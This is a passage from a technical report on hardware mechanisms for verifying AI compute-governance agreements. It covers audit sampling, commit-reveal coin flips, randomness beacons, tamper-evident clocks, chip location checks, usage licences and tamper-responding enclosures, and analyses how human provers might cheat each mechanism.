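A small *n* makes outputs repeat, which the statistical tests do not check for. With only 2^32 possible outputs, whole 128-bit numbers should start to repeat after about 77,000 of them, for the same reason that 32-bit nonces do. A tester who stored a few hundred thousand outputs and searched for exact duplicates would probably expose the Trojan. The attacker could delay the first repeat to about 5 billion outputs by choosing n = 64, but would then need up to 1.8 × 10^19 guesses for each number, which a state could manage for a few valuable keys.

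Becker and his co-authors believed that microscopes could not reliably show the altered dopants. A year later, in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) imaged them with an electron microscope, though the relevant layer could require up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) still expect imaging a whole chip this way to be costly.

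It may be easier for a device to XOR the outputs of two independent generators, which makes the result unpredictable to anyone who can't predict both. One generator could come from a manufacturer the prover trusts and the other from a manufacturer the verifier trusts. Both sides would still have to inspect the circuit that combines the outputs, but that circuit is simple.

### How many records to check

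A verifier usually can't check every record, but a random sample can be enough. If a share *p* of the records is false, one random check misses the false ones with probability 1 − p. The chance that *k* checks find at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) applies this to a gateway that hashes all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. In its example, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of detecting misreporting in 0.1% of records, since the chance of missing it is 0.999^3200, or about 0.04. A sample of 3,200 works as well for a billion records as for a million.

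Larger violations are much easier to find. Suppose the 10,000 accelerators in the running example perform 10^26 operations and every record covers the same amount of work. To hide a run of 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, the prover would have to falsify 10% of the records. Checking 31 records would then give a 96% chance of finding at least one falsified record.

The formula assumes that checking a false record always reveals it, and that the prover didn't know which records the verifier would choose. If the prover can predict the selection, it can make those 3,200 records accurate and falsify others, and the chance of detection falls to zero however many checks the verifier makes.

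A prover that can only influence the draw also gains a lot. If 0.1% of records are misreported, a fair draw of 3,200 records misses all of them about 4% of the time. If the prover can reject a draw and get a new one, it has a better than even chance of finding a draw that misses them within 17 attempts.

The verifier should therefore collect hashes of all the records before the draw, so that the prover can't change the records afterwards. Checks during the work instead need a secret seed inside the device, and the device must not reveal its choices. Petrie and Aarne point out that if the cryptographic circuits switch on only for the blocks they authenticate, an attacker may be able to tell which blocks those are. They suggest keeping the circuits running all the time.

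### A coin flip between parties who distrust each other

A prover who makes the draw can choose harmless records. A verifier who makes it could choose the records that reveal most about the prover's business and call the choice random. Cryptographers solve this with a coin flip to which both sides contribute:

1. The prover and the verifier each pick a long random number and keep it secret.
2. Each sends the other a hash of its name and number. This is its commitment.
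3. Once both commitments have arrived, each reveals its number.
4. Each checks the other's number against the commitment.
5. They XOR the two numbers and use the result to select the records.

If the prover's number begins 1011 and the verifier's begins 0110, their XOR begins 1101. Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, because the hash would no longer match, so the result is random as long as one of the two chose randomly. The names in the hashes prevent the prover from forcing a result of zero by copying the verifier's commitment, waiting for the verifier to reveal its number and then revealing the same number.

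Whoever reveals last still has an advantage. If the verifier reveals first, the prover can calculate the result before deciding whether to reveal its own number. If the result is unfavorable, the prover can't alter it, but it can claim that its computer crashed and ask to start again. If the parties agree to restart whenever this happens, the prover gets repeated attempts, which make a draw that is harmless to it likely. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no two-party protocol can completely remove such bias if either party can stop early.

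The parties can make stopping early useless or expensive:

- **Order.** The prover reveals first, which gives the advantage to the verifier. This protects the audit but not the prover's secrets.
- **Penalties.** The agreement treats a refusal to reveal as a failed audit. It would need some allowance for real breakdowns, which the prover could then use up deliberately.
- **Deposits.** Each side splits its number among several outsiders beforehand. If it refuses to reveal, enough of them together can reconstruct the number.
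- **Delay.** The parties put the combined number through a calculation that takes, say, an hour on any hardware. The deadline for revealing passes before anyone can learn the result.

Cankaya et al. have the two sides prepare coin flips in bulk and use them in a fixed order, so that their gateway can fill in random fields in network traffic without waiting. This would not work for audits unless the prover had already committed to the records, because it would know the draws in advance.

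### Public randomness beacons

A randomness beacon publishes a new random number at regular intervals. The parties agree on a future number, such as the first one after noon tomorrow, and a public program uses it to select the records. Anyone can repeat the selection later. Beacon numbers are unsuitable as keys because everyone can read them.

| Source of the draw | New value | Who could know it early | Who could influence it |
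|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | On request | Whoever reveals last | Whoever reveals last, by refusing |
| NIST's beacon | Every minute | NIST | NIST |
| drand, run jointly by universities and companies | Every few seconds | Enough members acting together | Nobody can choose the value, but members can withhold it |
| Hash of the latest Bitcoin block | About every ten minutes | The miner who finds the block | A miner who discards the block and loses the reward |

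NIST's beacon might be acceptable for American regulation, but China would have little reason to trust a US agency to select the records in a treaty audit. Bitcoin has no single operator, but the reward for a block is small compared with what a state might gain from a favourable draw. In drand, each value is a joint signature that requires a set number of members to produce. Only one valid signature exists for each round, so the members cannot choose the value.

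The parties can also combine a beacon with a coin flip. They commit and reveal as before, then XOR the result with a beacon value published after the deadline for revealing. The last party to reveal then can't predict the draw, so it gains nothing by refusing to reveal. If the prover secretly controlled enough drand members to learn the beacon value early, it would regain the advantage of revealing last, but it still couldn't choose the draw.

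## Tamper-evident clocks and precise timing

An audit draw based on a beacon value is fair only if the prover committed to its records before the value was published. Other parts of a compliance scheme also depend on time. Compute accounting multiplies chips by hours, outside data may have to be three months old, and licences expire. The prover owns most of the clocks involved, and also the building and the power supply.

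### Order, elapsed time and calendar time

A monotonic counter shows only the order of events. It can show that log entry 41 came before entry 42, but not whether they were a second or a year apart. A timer that counts the ticks of an oscillator measures elapsed time, such as 30 days since the chip started. Calendar time also requires a starting point, which has to come from outside the device.

| Rule or check | What it needs | Source |
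|---|---|---|
| No log entry is missing or out of order | Order | A counter on the chip |
| Chip-hours add up to the fleet's capacity | Elapsed time, including time switched off | A clock on the chip |
| No more than a set number of operations a month | A count of operations and calendar time | The chip's meter, with the chip's clock or the verifier's |
| Outside data is three months old | Calendar time | A public record |
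| A licence ends on a set date | Calendar time | A clock on the chip |
| A licence covers a set amount of use | A count of use | A counter on the chip |
| The chip is within 100 km of a given place | Elapsed time over a few milliseconds | A clock at that place |

### Precision and trustworthiness

Ordinary quartz is precise enough for compute accounting. An error of 20 parts per million comes to

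86,400 seconds × 20 / 1,000,000 ≈ 1.7 seconds a day

or about eight minutes over 289 days. In that time the 10,000 accelerators in the running example perform 2 × 10^21 operations, a fifty-thousandth of the limit. Nasrullah and Anwar (2025), in *SoK: State of the time*, a survey of attacks on digital clocks, think that cheap crystals can drift much more, by several minutes a day. Even three minutes a day would add up to only 14 hours, or 0.2% of the limit.

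Missing days are far more serious. If the fleet works for 30 days that never enter the record, it performs

30 × 86,400 × 4 × 10^18 ≈ 10^25 operations

which is a tenth of the limit. The prover doesn't need an inaccurate clock for this. It can set the clock back, or cut its power while the accelerators keep working. For compute accounting, a cheap quartz clock that the prover can't reset is better than an atomic clock that it can.

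### When the host supplies the time

In an ordinary computer, a circuit counts the vibrations of a crystal, and the operating system converts the count into a date and time, which it occasionally corrects using a server on the network. A program inside a TEE is isolated from the operating system but often still has to get the time from it. If the prover runs the operating system, it can delay the reply. Signing the timestamp does not reveal the delay, because a timestamp that was correct when signed still has a valid signature if it arrives an hour late.

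SGX had a trusted time function, but its replies passed through the operating system, which could delay them. Newer versions let an enclave read the processor's tick counter directly. However, *State of the time* points out that processors designed for virtual machines add an offset to this counter, and privileged software can change that offset. Intel's TDX and an optional AMD feature called Secure TSC protect the counter from the hypervisor. The counter still starts from an arbitrary point, so a confidential virtual machine needs an outside source for the date.

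*Trusted Timing Services with TIMEGUARD* (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2024) describes how a malicious operating system could delay timestamps without arousing suspicion. A constant delay could pass for a slow component, a steadily growing delay for a drifting crystal, and a delay that grows at a varying rate for the effect of temperature changes. A constant delay doesn't change the measured length of a job, but a growing one makes the job look shorter. To pass off 295 days of work as 250, the host would have to add about 3.7 hours of delay every day. No working crystal drifts that much, so a single comparison with a reliable outside clock would expose the tampering.

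Researchers have tried to give SGX enclaves a better clock. Timeseal protects the trusted time function against delays, and T3E takes its time from the server's TPM. Nasrullah and Anwar's survey finds two flaws in both. First, only programs inside the TEE can use the protected time, so more code has to move in, and a bug in that code endangers everything else there. Second, neither design can securely synchronise with outside time. The second flaw matters more for compliance, since a metering program would probably run inside the TEE anyway. The survey recommends a fixed-rate counter that no software can write to and a separate synchronisation processor that the host can't control. A guarantee processor could handle the synchronisation.

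*On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) builds trusted time into a TEE for cars. Its toolkit, Keyfort, extends the security monitor, the small piece of trusted firmware that manages enclaves on processors with the open RISC-V design. The paper addresses a problem much like the verifier's, since an owner who pays for a car feature by the hour has a reason to make the car under-report its use.

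Keyfort reserves the processor's tick register for the security monitor, so other firmware can't change it. The monitor records the time whenever the processor enters or leaves an enclave and adds up the differences to get the enclave's total running time. Keyfort takes about 750 lines of code, of which 50 implement trusted time, 160 protect against rollback, and 540 handle updates and moves between devices.

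Code this short is feasible to audit, but Wilde and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the monitor or the hardware, which the verifier would have to establish separately. Their clock also counts from the last restart, so it gives neither the date nor how long the machine was off.

### Counters that survive a restart

A program that meters work for months has to save its total to disk and load it again after a restart. As with encrypted memory, the prover could put back an older copy, such as last week's. A monotonic counter prevents this:

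1. Before each save, the program adds one to the counter, which now stands at 42.
2. It encrypts the total together with the number 42 and saves the file.
3. After a restart, it decrypts the file and compares the number with the counter.

Last week's file might contain the number 35. The program would then refuse to continue.

But if the power fails between the first two steps, the newest file contains 41 and an honest machine appears to have cheated. O'Gara and colleagues warn designers to consider an adversary who deliberately cuts the power at such moments. Memory that keeps a value without power is also slow and wears out, so a chip cannot update it after every operation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count about once an hour, with a capacitor to power one last save when the power fails. A chip without a capacitor could instead save hourly and add an hour's maximum use to its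 count at every start. A power cut could then never lower the total, though an honest operator would lose up to an hour of its allowance each time. Burning a fuse for each event, as Baker and colleagues suggest for certificates, is practical only for rare events such as the use of a licence.

Counters do not prevent cloning. A prover can start two copies of the metering program from the same up-to-date file, and both will pass the rollback check. The prover can then give each copy half the work, save and report the total from one, and discard the other. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) examined 72 SGX-based designs in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* and found about 20% vulnerable to cloning, including some that used monotonic counters. In Keyfort, the security monitor refuses to start a second copy unless the program's settings allow it.

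Replacing a broken machine causes another difficulty, because the hardware counter stays in the old one. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes TALOS, a system that carries the old value across as an offset. If the old counter stood at 42 and the new one starts at zero, the program adds 42 to every reading. The old machine also has to stop permanently, or the prover would have two counters with the same history.

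### Building a tamper-evident clock

The original flexHEG memo called for a real-time clock protected by the device's tamper detection. It gave no design, but the parts are fairly standard.

The crystal oscillator usually sits outside the processor, where a prover could replace it with a signal generator. *State of the time* also describes research in which a laser heated a crystal and changed its frequency. An insider could do this to a machine without leaving any digital trace. Enclosing the oscillator within the protected boundary blocks both attacks.

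The prover can still change the clock's rate by heating or cooling the whole device. O'Gara and colleagues suggest correcting the clock continuously for temperature and pressure, and perhaps deleting the device's keys if sensor readings are abnormal. A second oscillator of a different type would help, because heat or a voltage change is unlikely to affect both equally. The device would record a fault if the ratio of their frequencies moved outside its normal range.

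A bare clock can run for years on a coin battery, but tamper sensors need more power. O'Gara and colleagues propose replaceable batteries outside the enclosure and smaller ones inside. If someone removes the outer batteries, the inner ones keep the clock running and trigger a response after a delay long enough for ordinary maintenance.

If all the power fails, the clock can't measure how long it was off. When it restarts, it should add one to a permanent count of gaps and mark its time as unknown until it gets a new time from an outside source. Every attestation includes the number of gaps. The verifier can assume the accelerators were running during each gap unless the prover has other evidence that they were off. An unexplained 30-day gap would add 10^25 operations to the prover's total.

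**Signed outside time.** To set the clock, the device exchanges messages with a time server:

1. The device notes its own reading, *a*, and sends the server a nonce.
2. The server signs the nonce together with the current time, T.
3. The device notes its reading, *b*, when the reply arrives, and checks the signature.

The server must have signed after *a* and before *b*. At the moment the reply arrives, the correct time is therefore between

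T and T + (b − a)

If the exchange takes 0.2 seconds, the clock is right to within 0.2 seconds. A prover who holds the reply back for an hour increases the possible error to an hour, but the device can reject any reply that takes longer than a second. If the prover blocks replies altogether, the device has to rely on its own oscillator, which would be off by about 52 seconds after 30 days at 20 parts per million. If the next signed time differs from the device's clock by more than that, the device should record a fault.

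Time from a broadcast, such as GPS, offers less protection. The receiver sends no nonce, so an attacker can record the signal and replay it later. Nasrullah and Anwar cite a proof that one-way time transfer is inherently vulnerable to delay.

The owner of the time server can also influence the clock. A verifier could move it forward to make licences expire early, and a prover could hold it back. The device could query one server from each side and accept the time only if the time ranges they report overlap.

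### Dating a record from both sides

Sometimes a verifier can date a record without trusting any clock on the prover's premises. If the record contains a beacon value that came out at noon, somebody must have completed the record after noon, since nobody could have guessed the value. If the prover publishes the record's hash at one o'clock, the record must have existed by then:

noon ≤ completion of the record ≤ one o'clock

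Publishing a hash doesn't reveal the record, although an outsider could try to guess a short record and compare hashes. Adding a secret random number to the record prevents this.

These limits apply to the record, which the prover could write long after the work. Regular meter readings avoid this problem. Suppose each accelerator signs its running count every hour together with the latest beacon value, and the prover publishes a hash before the next value comes out. The difference between two successive counts is then the work done within a window of at most two hours. One hash can cover all 10,000 accelerators, so 289 days would need 6,936 hashes, or about 330 KB with SHA-384. The prover could no longer wait until the end of the year and invent a consistent history, although the counts could still be wrong if the meter was inaccurate.

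A prover could also publish hashes of several versions and later reveal whichever one suits it. To prevent this, the two sides should agree on a single place to publish, and each record should include the hash of the previous record.

Parties who prefer not to use a public record can timestamp each other's records. The prover sends a hash of its record to the verifier, who signs it with the time of receipt. The prover then adds its own time and signs as well, and both keep copies. If the two times differ by more than an agreed limit of one minute, the parties find out that day, while both can still check their clocks. This method would suit a data centre's external network connection, where Cankaya and colleagues propose recording all traffic.

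### Location from signal delay

Signal delay can show roughly where a chip is. A verifier could use this to confirm that a declared chip is still near its declared data centre, but most of the interest comes from export controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) gives one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) suggested that regulators could use location checks to find missing chips.

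A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce and measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second, so

greatest possible distance = 200,000 km/s × round trip / 2

A reply within one millisecond means the chip is no more than 100 km away, and a timing error of ten microseconds changes that limit by 1 km. The landmark's clock measures the delay, so the chip doesn't need its own. An ordinary clock is accurate enough for the landmark, because an error of 20 parts per million over a millisecond is 20 nanoseconds, or about two metres.

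A prover who delays the reply only makes the chip look farther away, so officials "can rule out that the chip is further away", as Erich Grunewald, a researcher on chip smuggling, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. This holds only if the key has not left the chip. Someone with a copied key could use a laptop next to the landmark to answer for an accelerator on another continent. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying chips by the physical characteristics of their hardware instead, and reports re-identifying up to 100% of GPUs in small tests.

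Petrie and colleagues describe a more private version in which the chip measures its distance from the landmark and reports only that it is in a permitted area. This gives the prover a reason to tamper with the chip's clock. If the clock ran at half speed, a 20-millisecond round trip would appear to take 10 milliseconds, and the chip would seem half as far away.

The figure of 100 km also assumes fibre. Radio signals travel at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second, so a prover with a direct radio link could be up to 150 km away. Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, and some methods allow for this by assuming fewer kilometres per millisecond. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a prover could exploit this allowance by renting a private fibre or satellite link. A cautious verifier would therefore assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum.

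Even this strict limit is useful over long distances. Suppose a company buys chips for a data centre in southern Malaysia, and a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from them within ten milliseconds. The reply could not have come from the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 km from Singapore, because a signal would take at least 13 milliseconds to get there and back.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested the method on a rented cloud GPU with public measurement servers as landmarks. The delays ruled out nine of 11 false locations around the world and were consistent with the true one. One of the 169 landmarks that responded gave a physically impossible result because its registered location was wrong. The method discards such outliers, but a verifier would want landmarks whose positions it had checked itself.

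Varying delays limit how strict the verifier can be. If it rejected every reply slower than the fastest honest one, it would reject almost all honest replies, so it has to allow some slack. A smuggler can use the slack to relay messages between the landmark's area and a chip somewhere else. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, estimate the distance that a relay can hide as

hidden distance = 200,000 km/s × (time limit − fastest honest reply) / 2

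One proposal is to put a 5G radio in the same package as the GPU, so that replies don't pass through the prover's server. In simulations, an ordinary 5G connection needed 39.28 milliseconds of slack, enough to hide a relay of about 3,900 km. A low-latency 5G service reduced the slack to 2.60 milliseconds, enough to hide a relay of about 260 km. The simulated network had only one device per cell and no other traffic, so a busy data centre might need more slack. The radio also requires new chips.

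Checks over the internet could start sooner. According to Transformer, developers have already demonstrated them with H100s, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) says that manufacturers could add the function through a firmware update. But in March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements in the proposed US Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA is a member, yet Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA representatives had told him privately that they could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. In November, Congress was considering whether to include the bill in its annual defence legislation. The committee's version,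 quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the government up to a year after enactment to require some form of verification, for which on-site audits would also qualify.

### Licences by date and licences by amount

An accelerator whose licence ends on a set date needs a trustworthy clock, because a prover who can stop the clock can use a three-month licence indefinitely. If licences have no end date, the prover could collect them for a year and use them all at once, which is why O'Gara and colleagues want real-time clocks in licensed chips.

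Licences for a counted amount of use avoid the need for a clock on the chip. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each accelerator. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as routing data, and works as follows:

1. When the power comes on, the block sets its usage allowance to zero.
2. It generates a random nonce and sends it to whoever issues the licences.
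3. The issuer signs a licence for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation the block performs reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops.

The nonce keeps the prover from using a licence twice. The blocks contain only the issuer's public key, so there is no secret for the prover to steal. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. If the issuer doesn't trust a chip's random number generator, Petrie suggests using a block that combines its own identifier with a count of licences used. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 bits of one-time programmable memory.

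The two kinds of licence suit different rules:

| | Ends on a date | Covers a counted amount |
|---|---|---|
| What the chip has to protect | A clock and its backup power | A counter and a source of nonces |
| If the chip sits idle | The licence runs out anyway | The allowance remains |
| If the power fails | The licence survives if the clock does | The chip needs a new licence |
| What a cheat would try | Stopping the clock or setting it back | Saving up allowance, or raising the counter's value |
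| Best suited to | A rule that takes effect on a certain day | A limit on total operations |

With counted licences, the issuer can use its own clock to control the pace of computation. In the running example, each accelerator performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. If the issuer licenses only that many per accelerator each day, the fleet needs at least 289 days to reach 10^26 operations, whatever the prover does to the clocks in the building. This assumes that the issuer can translate the operations a block counts into the accelerator's total. O'Gara and colleagues report Petrie's earlier argument for counting clock cycles, which are easy to track and roughly proportional to the work. If licences count cycles, a prover who slows an accelerator's clock also slows the accelerator's work.

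Counted licences are weaker when the rules change suddenly. Suppose states agree to pause large training runs from 1 July. A prover that had left its chips powered but idle for the previous 90 days, and had kept requesting licences, would still have an allowance of 3.1 × 10^25 operations. Capping the balance at a few days' use would largely solve this. But the cap can't be too low, because chips that can't reach the issuer stop working when their balance runs out. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which leaves time to restore a broken connection or even deliver new licences on a storage device.

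Licences can also depend on location. PowerCATS, an earlier design that measures delays over power lines, permanently disables a chip that fails a location check by overwriting its key. Rajaraman and colleagues set their time limit so that one honest reply in 1,000 arrives too late. If each accelerator in a fleet of 10,000 were checked hourly, overwriting the key after every late reply would permanently disable about ten accelerators an hour. Their design instead gives the chip a short lease after each successful check. If the lease runs out, the chip stops until it passes another check. The verifier investigates only if a chip fails at least nine of its last 1,000 checks. If failures were independent, an honest chip would have about a one-in-a-million chance of failing that many in a given 1,000 checks. The whole fleet would have about a 1% chance of a false alarm in the six weeks that 1,000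 hourly checks take.

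## Enclosures that reveal or respond to tampering

Someone with an open server and a workbench can slow a clock, bypass a sensor or copy a key, so a verifier also has to know that nobody has altered the device. An enclosure such as the one in the flexHEG proposal is meant to provide that assurance. It protects its contents only once closed, so it cannot rule out alterations made before delivery.

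| Technique | What it detects | Power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal | Opening of a case, cover or door | None | A skilled attacker can often defeat it, and somebody has to inspect it |
| Camera | People handling the equipment | Continuous | Staged scenes and synthetic video |
| Conductive mesh | Cutting or drilling through the wall | Continuous, with a battery | Openings for cooling; false alarms |
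| Radio sensing | Objects moved or inserted inside | Continuous, with a battery | Blind spots; disturbance from fans and heat |
| Physically unclonable function | Damage to the enclosure, even while unplugged | Only when it generates its key | Too slow to react to an attack in progress |

### Seals and cameras

A seal is a tag, wire or label that breaks or deforms when someone opens what it closes. It must be hard to copy, or a prover could break it and replace it with a copy. FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic hardware, requires uniquely numbered or otherwise identifiable seals at Level 3 and above, according to AMD's *Physical Security*.

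Seals have a poor record. Roger Johnston, who led a group that tested them at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reported with a colleague in 1997 that they had defeated all 94 types they studied, some of them electronic, using quick, cheap, low-tech methods. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals are apparently breakable too, but think it would be hard to defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing. That is plausible if a company runs the data centre, because its technicians might talk, but less reassuring if a state runs it and can practise on spare seals.

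Inspectors must also confirm that they are looking at the right machine. In 2026, US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle AI chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recounts that the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines already shipped. One defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The paper recommends checking everyone's credentials, looking for tampering on the stickers and testing whether the equipment works. An inspector could also have each machine sign a fresh nonce, which a replica could not do without a hidden connection to the real chip.

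Nuclear inspectors combine seals with cameras that run day and night, and most data centres already have cameras. Video shows who approached a rack between inspections. But an operator can stage what the camera sees or fake the feed with AI, so the camera needs its own signing key and tamper protection.

### Conductive meshes

In a mesh, a thin conducting track winds back and forth through the walls of the enclosure, and a circuit inside constantly measures the track's resistance or capacitance. A drill that cuts the track or joins two parts of it changes the reading, and the device reacts.

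Anderson (2020), in *Tamper Resistance*, traces how banks' security modules came to use this design. In early modules, opening the lid cut the power to the memory that held the keys. Later modules encased the electronics in solid epoxy, and later still, manufacturers added wires inside the epoxy. The IBM 4758, the leading commercial cryptographic processor of the early 2000s, had four overlapping zigzag tracks in a urethane sheet. IBM embedded the sheet in a chemically similar material so that an attacker cutting into it would have trouble finding the tracks.

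Simpler tamper-responding enclosures have proved vulnerable. In 2018, Sergei Skorobogatov exposed a chip surrounded by wires in epoxy while its battery was still powering it. Some chips have a small mesh on their surface, but instruments that can cut and rebuild the mesh's tracks rent for about $100 an hour. A mesh protects only while it has power, so these devices contain a battery.

### Radio sensing

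Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, monitored the space inside the case instead of its walls. One antenna in a closed metal case transmits and another receives. The signal reflects off everything in between, so its strength across many frequencies forms a fingerprint of the interior. The device records a reference fingerprint at the start and raises an alarm when

distance(current fingerprint, reference fingerprint) > threshold

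In an empty box, the system reliably detected a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm inside. Detection was harder in a working server because its fans and changing temperature also affect the signal. For ten days, Staat and colleagues switched a server between idle and full load while a robot inserted a 1 mm needle 40 mm deep at 117 positions. With the threshold set just high enough to avoid any false alarm, a laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the positions, and cheap radio chips detected it at 90 to 108.

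These results are promising but narrow. The 117 positions exclude about 50 others that the needle could reach but the radio covered poorly, and all the needles were metal. The threshold also came from the same ten days of data. Ten days on one server is too short to show whether a server would raise a false alarm once a month or once a century, a difference that matters to an operator with thousands of them.

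Unlike a mesh, radio sensing allows repairs, because a technician can open the case, replace a part and record a new reference. The verifier would have to be present for the recording, since whoever records the reference decides what counts as untouched.

An attacker who built a copy of the case might learn what signal the receiver expects and imitate it. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) therefore added a board with 64 small reflectors that the device can switch unpredictably. Without knowing the current setting, an attacker can't tell which signal to imitate.

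The board also improves detection when the system uses a narrow radio band. The system detected a needle at all 250 positions in a desktop computer when it used 7 GHz of radio spectrum, but using such a wide band may break radio regulations. In a band of only 20 MHz, it missed 77% of the insertions. With the board's reflectors set at random, it missed between 36% and 70% in the same band, depending on the setting.

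### Physically unclonable functions

Manufacturing leaves small differences between enclosures, and a physically unclonable function (PUF) turns such differences into a secret key. In an enclosure PUF, the device might measure the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure's walls each time it starts, calculate the key from them, and use the key to decrypt its firmware and attestation key.

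If someone drills through the enclosure wall while the device is unplugged, the measurements change and the device can no longer calculate the key. The key isn't stored anywhere, so there is nothing to erase and the device needs no battery in transit or storage. The measurements also vary slightly with temperature and age. The device has to correct for this, so it might not detect an attacker's damage if it is small enough to fall within the tolerance.

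Calculating the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop an attack on a running device, where the key is already in the chip's registers. O'Gara and colleagues describe designs in which the same sensors switch to continuous monitoring after start-up and delete the key if they detect an intrusion. They also warn that the more common PUFs, which use variations in a chip's memory cells, do not protect the rest of the chip.

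A PUF is a poor way to stop a prover from using an opened accelerator. It works only if the accelerator cannot run without the data that the key decrypts, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that a prover would need to get that firmware only once to unlock all its devices, and that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

### What the top rating covers

FIPS 140-3 has four levels of physical security, which atsec (2019), a testing laboratory, summarises roughly as follows:

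| Level | Requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components |
| 2 | Evidence of tampering; an opaque covering or enclosure |
| 3 | Detection and response for covers and doors; a strong enclosure or coating; protection from direct probing; environmental protection or testing |
| 4 | Detection and response on all sides; environmental protection; defences against induced faults |

The environmental requirements cover attacks that push the device outside its normal range of temperature or voltage. At level 3 the manufacturer can either build in protection or show by testing that these conditions do not compromise security; at level 4 it must build in protection. A device that detects an intrusion should immediately erase its unprotected secrets.

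The top two levels, 3 and 4, are more than one step apart because IBM engineers originally proposed six levels, and the first US standard adopted the lowest three and the highest. Anderson writes that experts could often break level 3 devices easily, so a treaty requiring only level 3 would set a weak standard.

Petrie and Aarne counted only four products that had reached level 4 by April 2025, all sold by IBM or a company called Private Machines. IBM's are cryptographic cards that plug into a server. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* describes the ENFORCER SRX1 as a complete server with the top rating, which suggests the approach can work for something larger than a card.

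These ratings come from the older FIPS 140-2. NIST has moved the IBM 4767 to its historical list, and *Certificate #4558*, for the IBM 4770, had an end date of 21 September 2026. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, a newer Private Machines device was awaiting review under FIPS 140-3 in September 2025. A verifier who requires a current rating has very little to choose from, though an expired certificate doesn't mean anyone has broken the device.

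The IBM 4758 had the top rating, and Anderson and his students worked on it from 2000 to 2005 without finding a way to attack the hardware. But Anderson and Mike Bond found flaws in the banking software that most customers ran on it. A programmer with access to the host computer could make the module leak PINs or keys by sending a series of valid commands, which involved no physical tampering for the enclosure to detect. In compliance checking, the prover controls the host computer, so the commands that a guarantee processor accepts need as much scrutiny as its enclosure.

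Nobody has publicly broken the current level 4 devices, but their makers publish little about them, so few outsiders can test them properly. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today. They find it hard to estimate the cost per device, which matters a great deal if the prover has to defeat a thousand enclosures.

### When evidence is enough

Verification only requires that tampering leave a trace. If a prover opens some enclosures, copies the keys and signs false reports, the verifier finds the damage at the next inspection and stops trusting anything those devices have signed since the previous inspection.

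Evidence of tampering that is found only at the next inspection comes too late for enforcement. If inspections are 90 days apart, the 10,000 accelerators in the running example could perform 3.1 × 10^25 operations before anyone looked at a seal. An enforcement device may have to react to some attacks within milliseconds. The radio systems that Staat and colleagues tested took 250 and 700 milliseconds per measurement, although nobody had optimized them for speed.

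Inspectors don't have to examine every enclosure. Suppose each accelerator has its own, the prover has altered 1% of them, and inspectors check 300 at random. If the seal always shows interference, the sampling formula gives the chance of finding at least one altered device as

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

If the seal shows interference only half the time, each check has a 0.5% chance of success:

1 − 0.995^300 ≈ 78%

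About 600 checks would bring this back to 95%.

The second calculation assumes that each seal fails independently, for instance because the prover's technicians sometimes make mistakes. But "half the time" could also mean that the prover has an even chance of having a method that never leaves a trace. The chance of detection is then half of 95%, or about 48%, and no number of checks can raise it above 50%. Fitting several unrelated kinds of seal to each enclosure would help more than adding checks.

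Altering 1% of the accelerators would hide at most about 10^24 operations over the 289 days. To hide 10^25, the prover would have to alter 1,000 devices, and 30 checks would then have a 79% chance of finding at least one, even if the seals worked only half the time.

Inspectors will also find accidental damage. If ordinary maintenance spoils 1% of seals, 300 checks will turn up about three spoiled seals even if nobody has tampered with the devices. The verifier therefore needs a way to follow up, such as opening the affected device and comparing it with an unaltered one.

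### Erasing keys or disabling the chip

Certified security modules normally respond to an intrusion by erasing their keys, so the device can no longer sign attestations. After a false alarm, the verifier can inspect the device and install new keys. But the accelerator still works, so a prover who no longer cares about attestations can go on using it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the erased keys could include one the chip needs to start up. Petrie and Aarne also propose that each device regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that the verifier can investigate any device that stops sending it.

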